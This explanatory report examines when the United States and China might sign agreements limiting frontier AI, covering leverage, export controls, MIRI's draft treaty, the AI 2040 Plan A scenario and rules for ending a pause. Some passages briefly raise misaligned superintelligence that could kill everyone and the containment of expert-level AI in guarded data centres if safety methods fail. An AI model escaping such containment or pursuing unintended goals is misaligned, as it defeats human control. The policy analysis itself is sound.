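# Regulating AI before or after one actor becomes dominant: timing and leverage in international agreements

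## What it means to regulate before or after dominance

International agreements on advanced AI would commit states to limits on how they build or use the most capable AI systems. Most proposals centre on the United States and China, the two leading countries, and they differ on timing almost as much as on content. An agreement could come while the leading countries are roughly level, after one has pulled somewhat ahead, or after one has become too strong for the others to resist.

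Suppose one country, the leader, has the most capable AI in the world, and the follower is second, some months behind. If they sign an agreement near parity, neither can predict which will be ahead in two years. If they sign while the leader has a modest lead, both know who is ahead, but the follower can still hope to catch up. If they wait until the leader is dominant, it can impose its will whether or not the follower signs.

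2026 looks most like the case of a modest lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. McGuire, who led American AI policy towards China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, puts the lead at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Most of the disagreement about dates starts with how much a lead of that size is worth.

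### A lead and a dominant position

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Both terms are loosely defined. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no single definition of AGI, though most of its definitions add some autonomy to human-level skill. The political scientist James Fearon, who wrote one of the essays, regards "vastly exceeds human capabilities" as more of a placeholder than a definition of superintelligence, and thinks it more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

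A lead is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and the same lead in months can represent very different gaps in capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a formal model of a pause between two rival powers, puts AI capability on a scale from 0, where AI systems automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every domain. Progress along the scale speeds up because better models make research more productive and computing power keeps growing. The whole climb takes 18 months at full speed, and the second half of the scale takes only about three of them. A country six months behind at the start trails by about 0.06. The same equation implies that a country still six months behind when the leader finishes would trail by about 0.7, about twelve times as much. Gan's inputs describe a scenario and do not estimate anything about real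 countries, but in any model where progress accelerates, a fixed lead in months becomes a larger gap in capability over time.

Catch-up time is a separate measure of how long a follower that keeps advancing needs to reach a leader that has stopped. In Gan's base case, a follower six months behind needs twelve months. This is because most of its progress had come from diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods by publication, copying or theft, which runs out as the gap closes.

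A dominant position is a lead large enough that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. The usual name for this, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that such an advantage depends on what everyone else has, so a technology able to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve much less today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party might have to be safe from any present or future attack.

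A country can be well ahead in AI without dominating anyone. It still has to turn its better models into a way to overcome its rivals' means of resistance, which may include nuclear weapons. Fearon's example is North Korea, which the United States cannot safely invade even though North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the American one. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, an essayist quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents, if the leader's AI improves from roughly human-level to far superhuman in that time.

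The two views imply different timelines. If Aschenbrenner is right, the period of modest lead is very short, because the lead could turn into dominance before diplomats have agreed on an agenda. If Fearon is right, dominance over a nuclear-armed rival may never arrive, so those waiting for it before they negotiate may never get the chance.

### What each side can bargain with

Leverage is the power to obtain terms by what one can grant, withhold or threaten. In the American debate the word mostly refers to chips. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so the United States can relax its export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to a rival), or threaten to tighten them, to obtain concessions. In one proposed exchange, known as "chips for safety", Washington would ease the controls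 and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, would instead make access to next-generation chips conditional on audited safety standards. A country that broke the standards would stop receiving chips, and its hardware might even be deactivated remotely.

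Market access is the most obvious source of leverage for both sides. In *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), a collection from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group describes how the American and Chinese governments spent 2025 raising tariffs to prohibitive levels and using export controls that could have paralysed supply chains. They then settled into a truce, each aware of the harm the other could still do. A country that trails in AI can therefore still have plenty of leverage.

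Military force is the most severe option. Brundage allows a coalition of compliant states to make a credible threat of security action in extreme cases, such as AI systems that help spread weapons of mass destruction. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike because the coalition would be enforcing a standard written beforehand. The distinction seems weak, as he partly concedes, and it disappears if nobody has agreed on a standard.

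A leader can also offer the technology itself, through early access to commercial products or preferential access to what its researchers have learned. This offer should become more attractive as the lead grows, because the follower has more to gain.

The follower's consent, by contrast, is worth most when the two countries are near parity. The follower will eventually overtake a leader that stops alone, so a leader that wants everyone to stop needs the follower's agreement, and the follower can demand concessions in return. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reflects this by making the United States and China the first members of its governing council, because the agreement cannot work without them. Once the leader is dominant, the follower's consent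 is worth very little, and whatever the follower receives depends on the leader's goodwill.

### What they might sign

"An agreement on AI" could mean anything from a telephone line to a merged research programme, and the best time for one kind of agreement may be a poor time for another.

Incident notification is the least demanding measure. Each side warns the other when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, a serious accident. The usual precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), an opinion piece, proposes similar crisis hotlines for AI malfunctions. The size of the lead hardly matters because neither side gives up any capability.

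Limits on use forbid particular applications of AI without restricting its development. The same opinion piece suggests red lines for AI in battle management. A lead begins to matter with this kind of limit, because a country that already has a capability gives up more by agreeing not to use it than a follower that has yet to develop it.

Limits on training go further, usually by capping the computing power a developer may use to train one AI system. Finke notes that such a cap would slow progress without stopping it, since better data and algorithms would still improve models. The signatories could raise the cap in steps as they met agreed conditions. Their choice of conditions may depend on how far ahead the leader is. Finke expects that a leader that cares most about reducing risk could, with a larger lead, accept conditions that follow the real danger more closely, even if they are harder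 to verify and have less precedent.

In a full pause, both countries stop making AI more capable, though safety research may continue. An agreement then has to set the level at which each one stops. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists two ways to freeze development at the existing frontier: hold every company at its current level, or let the laggards catch up to the leader. The choice makes little difference near parity, but with a lead of eight months it determines whether the leader keeps its advantage, so negotiators would probably spend much of their time on it.

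Parity also has a drawback. A breakout, which is a secret or sudden breach meant to win a lead before others can respond, succeeds more easily between countries with similar resources. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader reaches the frozen frontier in 4.4 months, compared with twelve months for the weaker follower in the base case. The terms of a pause are simplest to write when the two sides are alike, but that is also when the victim of a breach has the least time to respond.

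A joint project would pool researchers and computing power in one programme. Participants who were nearly equal would make comparable contributions. A leader far in front would supply most of the knowledge, and would seem to have little reason to agree unless the follower offered something else in return.

Of the measures listed, a promise to share the benefits depends most on timing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible agreement between the United States and China, made before either has superintelligence, that whichever gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. A country with a one-in-five chance of winning everything would get a fifth of the total on average, the same as a guaranteed 20 percent, but it would have a four-in-five chance of getting nothing. A government that dreads that outcome will prefer the guarantee.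 Once a country knows it has won, it no longer has that reason to accept 20 percent, or even 80. The winner would also have the motive and the power to break an earlier promise, a difficulty that political scientists call a commitment problem.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The trade-off between acting early and acting late is older than AI policy. David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he observes that people can control a technology early on but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". It is slow partly because of what he called entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the new one, so changing it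 means changing them too. He recommended favouring decisions that people can reverse cheaply if they turn out to be wrong, and keeping several technical options open.

On this account, a training cap signed today would rest partly on guesses about what larger models will do. Waiting ten years could provide evidence, but the cap would then have to restrain systems that armies and whole industries might by then rely on.

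Collingridge's dilemma is an imperfect fit for treaties between rivals, which he did not chiefly have in mind. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) observe in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that he is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, and that his approach to control presupposes a strong central power able to make and carry out laws. Two sovereign states have no such power above them. This makes early control harder than the dilemma suggests, because each government has to worry that restraint will give the other the lead. Collingridge did see part of this problem. According to Genus and Stirling, he counted competition between firms or nations among the things that make a technology hard to correct, because competitors concentrate on going faster along one path and stop considering alternatives.

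Rivalry between states also affects who can regulate late. A government that waits to regulate its own industry will find it very difficult, but it can still do so. Among rival states, only the dominant one may be able to regulate late, and its rules would mainly bind others.

Countries that negotiate before one actor is dominant do not know who will win, which gives them a reason to agree on fair shares. However, uncertainty about what the harms will be makes it hard for them to agree on what to forbid. People who favour different dates for an agreement tend to weigh these two effects differently.

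Four positions have emerged. One is that the United States and China should lead a halt to progress towards superintelligence before either has a decisive advantage. Another, McGuire's, is that the United States should first tighten export controls and widen its lead, and only then negotiate limits with China, which would have reason to fear the gap. Others would delay binding limits until governments know more about what the technology does and which dangers the rules have to address. The last group has little faith in treaties at any date and would rely on deterrence, with each state threatening to respond to a rival's bid for dominance.

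## The case for an agreement before any country leads decisively

Supporters of an early agreement want states to accept limits on AI while each still needs the others' consent. They argue that dominance would be hard to reverse, that a dominant country would have little reason to accept limits, that rivals who expected to be subordinated might strike first, and that cheating will become harder for inspectors to detect over time.

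A modest advantage could become permanent without any sudden breakthrough. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to one of the proposals described below, gives an example in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and advanced AI let the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the American economy would be about nine times larger after ten years, and America could easily defeat China. China could not recover by waiting, since the gap would widen every year. The growth rates are hypothetical, and the example assumes that China never copies whatever makes America grow faster.

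A country with a decisive lead would gain little by restraining itself for a rival's sake, but today's leader has no such lead. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused without other countries, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. As long as a competitor is close enough behind to matter, the United States therefore needs China to agree to a pause, and both need most other countries to join.

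A follower that sees dominance coming also has a reason to attack while it still can, perhaps by sabotaging the leader's data centres. The MIRI team says a halt would reduce the danger of AI that undermines deterrence and so gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. An agreement would remove the follower's motive to attack only if the follower expected the leader to comply, which is easier to believe while the leader is still too weak to ignore the consequences of cheating.

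The last premise is that verification, or checking that the other parties keep an agreement, will become harder with time. It is practical now because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The MIRI team expects it to get harder as hardware spreads and the supply chain loosens. Alexander thinks that once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, governments that distrust each other could no longer make a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few machines.

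These premises give the follower a better reason to sign than the leader. A government that fears only its rival's dominance has no reason to stop if it expects to become dominant itself. MIRI argues that nobody would win the race. Its researchers think developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, so a superintelligence would plausibly kill everyone no matter who built it. A leader that believes this has as much to lose as the follower. Supporters and critics of the proposals disagree mainly about how much of the case holds without that belief.

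### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's technical governance team published its draft agreement in November 2025. Its central rule would cap training runs at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

The draft's ceiling on training compute is low enough to prohibit repeating the runs that produced DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could still use existing models. The limit is cautious because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and setting it too high could do enormous harm.

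Since better algorithms could still improve models under the cap, the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. In a later post about countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI explains that citizens and firms of member states could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist the prohibited work anywhere. Auditors would interview researchers, whistleblowers would get protection and asylum, and former AI developers would get funded jobs in safer fields. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily detect an idea that may fit on a page.

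The governing council could later admit other powerful states alongside the United States and China. A technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the council objected. Any member or outsider that credibly moved towards superintelligence would face escalating responses, from sanctions to cyber operations to the seizure or disabling of hardware.

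MIRI expects governments to start with transparency and confidence-building, develop the means of verification together, and take on binding commitments gradually. This makes the draft agreement more diplomatically plausible, but if delay makes compliance harder to check, as the team argues, a slow approach uses up some of the time in which checking is easy.

The team acknowledges the drawbacks of an agreement. The world would forgo useful AI systems, inspections might leak sensitive information, industry and financial markets would suffer, and some governments might find new ways to exert authoritarian control. The United States would also give up its technological lead. The team accepts these drawbacks because it considers even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and far above the risks that regulators tolerate from nuclear power. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of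 respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That proportion is alarming, but most respondents gave a lower figure or none, and a government that agreed with them could reasonably decide that the drawbacks are too great.

### Plan A

The second proposal would slow AI development for about a decade and then let it continue. It comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story about what governments ought to do, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the nonprofit, whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described an uncontrolled race. In *AI 2040*, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

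In the scenario, the agreement comes in 2029. An American president concludes that AI is moving too fast to control, but advisers warn that if the United States slows down alone, China will gain a dangerous advantage. The president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. The authors simply assume that America acts wisely, but they require China to act in its own interest. According to Alexander, they think China would agree because it shares many of the same fears and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

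*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes an agreement in which training stops while two countries negotiate, and they locate and monitor nearly all AI chips. Training then resumes under what the paper calls total research transparency, which requires every frontier company to publish its algorithms and give outsiders access to its models. Each country also places its computing power where the other could destroy it, so either can respond to a breach but would lose its own computing power as a result. The paper calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

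In the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. To stop unequal growth from starting another arms race, the parties confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all of them can monitor.

Around 2035 the rise in capability almost stops, at about the level of the best human experts. The scenario uses this level because such systems would still resemble current ones, so existing safety methods might partly work on them. If those methods failed, people could probably still contain the systems inside heavily guarded data centres, which would not be true of a superintelligence. Many of these systems then spend several years working on alignment, under constant watch. Once people are confident of the results,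 in about 2040, progress towards superintelligence resumes. Alexander regards that date as chosen for the sake of the story, and would wait until 2100 if the trusted AI systems of 2040 advised it.

The agreement in Plan A is early only in the sense that no country dominates yet. In its 2029 scenario, the United States has a significant lead in capability and an advantage in computing power that will widen that lead. China's motive for an agreement is therefore easy to understand, but the American motive is less clear because the United States would publish the research that keeps it ahead.

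### Terms that both governments could accept

The concessions that would persuade China to join an agreement may also lead the United States to reject it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A gives China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a lasting place near the frontier, and that these are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections cannot solve this, because both governments might trust the inspectors completely and still dislike the terms.

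Friedman also objects to the authors' expectation that China's leaders will support an agreement once they understand what is at stake. They might understand and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international regime that exposed sensitive research and reduced the Communist Party's control.

A post on LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that the American lead in AI would frighten China. The post says it is unclear whether that lead will grow, whether it would lead to dominance, and whether China would notice if it did. China already leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, among other things. It is a confident, rising power that does not expect a downfall, so its outlook would have to change a great deal within a few years for it to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history as protection against one.

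One of Plan A's authors conceded that China would have much weaker reasons to want a deal if it caught up, or if it failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but argued that the United States would then have more reason to want one, since the side that is falling behind always has more to gain. This is true, but it only shifts the motive from China to the United States. Both countries will want the same deal at the same time only if neither can tell who is winning or both fear the technology itself. Plan A is set in a year when everyone can tell who is winning, so it depends on both countries fearing the technology.

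Some evidence suggests that this fear is spreading. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, found the results similar to his own company's. Carnegie nevertheless considers a grand bargain between the two countries "neither realistic nor desirable". It suggests they begin with a narrow conversation about the worst kinds of misuse, which neither government can contain alone. Friedman prefers a similar path, with limited inspections and concessions that either side could take back.

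Even an American president who supported Plan A could not carry it out alone. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Zvi's list of common criticisms in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* begins with "America would never do it." Friedman reports that the scenario's writers individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, but defend it as something to aim for.

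Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him, he now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress mostly builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This could be consistent with MIRI's estimate that China would catch up within about six months if China, like the follower in Gan's model, closed the gap by copying and then slowed down. In that case, the United States could risk moving first and offer China a matching agreement when the two were nearly level. However, it would have given up its lead before knowing whether China would accept.

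### Who would decide what to forbid

The LessWrong post quotes at length a scenario in which the agreement is in force in 2031 and a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The general rule is that a practice gets banned when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

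The post's author objects that Plan A leaves out the main purpose of an agreement, which is to keep raw power from settling every dispute. States join bodies such as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system for this reason. Under Plan A, they would give a rival the means to cripple their economy, and would want to know beforehand what happens between a disagreement and the use of those means. The author suspects the gap is no accident, since any tie-breaking rule acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

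Plan A's author answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still thinks case-by-case bargaining with full information is better than the present situation. Others see the openness as a substitute for a formal procedure. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, calls transparency the regime's main mechanism for deciding its rules. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that many independent auditors with deep access to every company's systems would judge safety better than a single, isolated regulator.

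Open auditing would probably produce better technical judgements, but it would not settle a case in which both governments have read the same evidence and want different things, as in the 2031 example. MIRI's draft provides for more institutions, including a council and a technical body, but a council that begins with two members can easily deadlock.

The threat of destruction makes this gap more serious. In nuclear deterrence, radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but the LessWrong post compares the AI version to a warning system made up of experts known for disagreeing with one another. A country might also destroy a rival's computing power for unrelated reasons, such as the rival's economy depending more on AI than its own. Friedman adds that data centres are valuable and, unlike submarines carrying nuclear missiles, exposed, so a government that feared losing them in a crisis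 might be tempted to act first.

### Countries outside the agreement

A pause between the leading countries could let someone else take the lead. MIRI takes this risk seriously because it thinks one reckless project anywhere would cancel out everyone else's caution. Countries outside the agreement could recruit researchers who had lost their work at home, host secret projects for members that wanted to cheat, and undercut companies that had to follow the rules.

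MIRI's reply depends mainly on controlling the supply of chips. American companies design most advanced chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only source of the machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition that included China, the United States and their close allies could deny outsiders new hardware, and the outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes. The coalition would restrict trade with countries that refused to join and sabotage any dangerous project they went ahead with.

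MIRI's historical examples are less reassuring than its account of the supply chain. It cites the sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as evidence that the world can deal with states that pursue forbidden technology, but North Korea built its weapons anyway. Nuclear non-proliferation can survive one such failure, whereas by MIRI's own reasoning its agreement could not.

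Friedman thinks that supporters of Plan A also underestimate the bargaining power of the countries they need most. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make an agreement possible through their hold over the supply chain, but each could use that hold to demand large concessions for cooperating, such as security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits.

### How an agreement should end

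If a pause collapses, the race that follows could be worse than the one it interrupted. Under Plan A, chip production continues and both countries learn the same methods. If the deal broke down in 2036, they would resume the race with AI at the level of top experts, far more computing power than today, and almost no gap between them. Gan's model of how long a pause lasts as computing power grows is relevant to how quickly one side could then pull ahead.

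Plan A treats collapse as likely enough to plan for. Friedman reports its estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement fails or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. Since the deal begins in 2029 and the restart comes in 2040, that estimate implies only slightly better than even odds of the agreement lasting through most of its intended term.

The authors respond that the time should be used quickly. Alexander favors a limited pause because treaties tend to break down within decades, a covert project (AI development hidden from the inspectors) would eventually become dangerous, and cheaper training would make monitoring impossible. He adds that delay also exposes people to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. He therefore wants the parties to get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two. Even if the agreement failed after that,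 the world would know more about alignment than it would have without one.

Others involved with the scenario would rather wait longer. In the LessWrong discussion of the announcement, one contributor suggested sharply cutting the supply of computing power, which might gain 15 to 30 years and would leave fewer chips for a renewed race. The AI Futures Project also describes a much longer shutdown, Plan S, and one of its authors conceded in the same discussion that it might be better than Plan A.

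Finke has done the most detailed work on ending an agreement, assuming a cap on training signed by China and the members of NATO. Finke surveyed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found that none defines when its purpose has been achieved. They mostly deal with early withdrawal. This omission is serious for AI because the parties will expect large benefits from resuming development and will want to know what they are waiting for.

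Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions, tests that the world must pass before the cap rises. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. One possible test is that paid attackers fail to extract anything harmful from a capable system. An absence of accidents would be a poor test, partly because someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident.

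Finke's idea comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they agreed on cuts. AI develops too fast to follow that order, so Finke would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for lifting them to be decided later. This is a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma, since governments could correct the rules as they learned.

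If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. An extension would also need agreement, so whichever country would do best in a renewed race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end. Companies that expected the cap to lapse could also spend the last year preparing to train much larger models.

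Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The worry is that an outsider obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before it opened. If no outsider could plausibly build frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

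MIRI's draft makes leaving much harder. A departing state must spend twelve months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters, and the remaining members may still act against it afterwards if it races for superintelligence. MIRI considers a former member the most dangerous outsider because members will hold most of the world's AI hardware. A strict exit rule reassures those who stay, but it also makes signing riskier, especially for a leader that would be giving up an advantage it could not easily regain.

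## The case for widening the lead first and negotiating from strength

McGuire thinks the United States should widen its AI lead before it signs any agreement. He is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and was once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He thinks nobody will persuade China to restrain itself on present terms.

McGuire argues that the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists misusing AI, and believes it can close an eight-month gap. Limits would stop it from catching up, so it has no reason to accept them and would probably cheat if it did. He thinks Beijing would negotiate seriously only if it saw a wide and fast-growing gap and regarded American AI as a grave threat to its security. Even modest limits on American systems would then be worth a great deal to it. It would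 also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American models could detect a breach and that Washington would retaliate.

McGuire sees three ways to change China's calculation. The United States could loosen its export controls and let China catch up, but its security would then depend on China's goodwill. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing, but that means relying on a disaster. He prefers "maximum pressure", which means closing the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle American chips or make their own with American tools. He thinks this could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Talks could continue in the meantime, but only about safety, not export controls.

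He added a historical argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on the day of Xi's White House visit in September 2026. He says every past treaty limiting two powers' strategic weapons came either at rough parity or after one side had decided it could not win. His model is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty did not cover the sea- and air-launched missiles in which America was ahead. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted this because he had concluded his country could not afford the race.

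Most of McGuire's other examples are treaties signed at parity. They support his claim that a country that is behind but still hopes to win won't sign, but they give no reason to widen the gap rather than close it. He wants to widen it because he wants the United States to stay ahead, and that preference is based more on a judgement about American interests than on the history of arms control.

### Two proposals from 2024

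Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays in which he predicted AGI by about 2027. He argued more explicitly that a lead of a year or two would give the United States time to work on safety, while a lead of only a month or two would force it to rush through the most dangerous stage of development. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

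Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It would secure the chip supply chain, delay its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share AI's benefits with any country that supported it, until its adversaries were better off giving up the contest. Such an agreement would be closer to a surrender than to a mutual limit, though Amodei meant the terms to be generous.

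Amodei has moved further since then. Anthropic still wants a longer lead, and in July 2026 it called for tighter export controls because Chinese companies were closing the gap by copying American models without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). But in September Amodei also called for the industry to slow its pace, with international cooperation as a later step. Aschenbrenner has since started an investment fund named after his essays and does not seem to have publicly revised their argument.

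Something like Amodei's coalition now exists. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including joint action against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so control over chips, money or energy seems to have mattered more than democracy in choosing members.

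### What export controls can do

Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. It can apply the ban to foreign manufacturers because nearly every advanced chip depends on some American technology. The first Trump administration used this dependence to cut off Huawei, and the Biden administration extended the method to all of China. McGuire tells this history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast debate with his colleague Sebastian Mallaby.

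McGuire expects the controls to hurt China more each year. He writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the computing power behind a frontier training run has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, while China's leading chipmaker is stuck with a production process that Nvidia last used for the A100. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and under the two companies' published plans they would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. McGuire told Mallaby that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

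His estimate that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year is consistent with figures from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which Feith cites in writing for the Hudson Institute, another think tank. By those figures, Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.89 million for the United States. That is between 0.9 and 2.3 percent of the American total, though the comparison is inexact because Huawei is only part of the Chinese industry.

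A year's production also differs from the computing power a country already has. The United States has roughly 16 times China's total computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so China has about 6 percent of the American level. Much of China's computing power comes from American chips. The 2 percent figure is therefore a better guide to what China could add by itself under strict controls than to what its companies can use today.

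### How long it takes to build a lead

Even perfect controls would widen the lead slowly. A lead measured in time can grow by at most one month per month, and only if the follower stops completely. Going from eight months to 18 would take at least ten months, and reaching 24 would take at least 16. If China kept moving at half the American pace, those waits would double to 20 and 32 months. McGuire says AI models double in capability every four months, so American models would double about five times in those 20 months, before serious negotiations had begun. This delay should worry anyone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years.

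The target may also be out of reach. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American companies. One way it follows them is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Stopping all such copying would be very hard and would still leave the lead short of 18 months. McGuire could fairly answer that the estimate describes today's gap, which a chip shortage would keep widening. But he conceded to Mallaby that Chinese companies gain more from distillation as American models improve, which makes a runaway lead less likely.

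The same estimate suggests a different policy, close to Kokotajlo's current view. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own industry and probably stay ahead without any agreement. If so, it doesn't need a 24-month lead before it can be careful.

American policy has so far fallen far short of maximum pressure. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and in December agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. It is unclear how many arrived, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. When McGuire spoke to Mallaby, a Chinese company could also legally train a model entirely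 on rented American cloud computers. The administration issued a rule aimed at overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies remotely only in November 2026.

Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2023 but now argues that they have failed, as he explained to The Wire China. McGuire can reasonably answer that the failure of leaky controls does not show that strict ones would fail. But Washington's policy reversals still weaken McGuire's case. His plan depends on convincing China that it cannot catch up, and China has good reason to expect another reversal after seeing three in a year.

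### Whether China would bargain or build

China has certainly built AI processors of its own. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI server market in 2025, with 1.65 million processors, while Nvidia's share fell to 55 percent from a claimed 95 percent before the export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. These shares count processors without adjusting for their power, so they make the Chinese companies look stronger than they are.

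David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, concluded that America should sell chips to China so that Huawei would have less reason to catch up. Stewart Baker, a former national security official, calls this "a delusion" in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025), arguing that China will pursue its own industry whatever America sells. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* likewise argues that China already depends on American chips and is still spending heavily to replace them.

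Baker's point supports McGuire against Sacks, but it also creates a problem for McGuire. If China will build its own chips under any policy, it may also keep hoping to catch up under any policy. McGuire replies that Huawei could multiply its output a hundredfold by 2027 and still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. That is persuasive for the next few years, but China's leaders may not believe it. McGuire has allowed that they may not fully appreciate how few chips their industry can make, though he thinks this unlikely.

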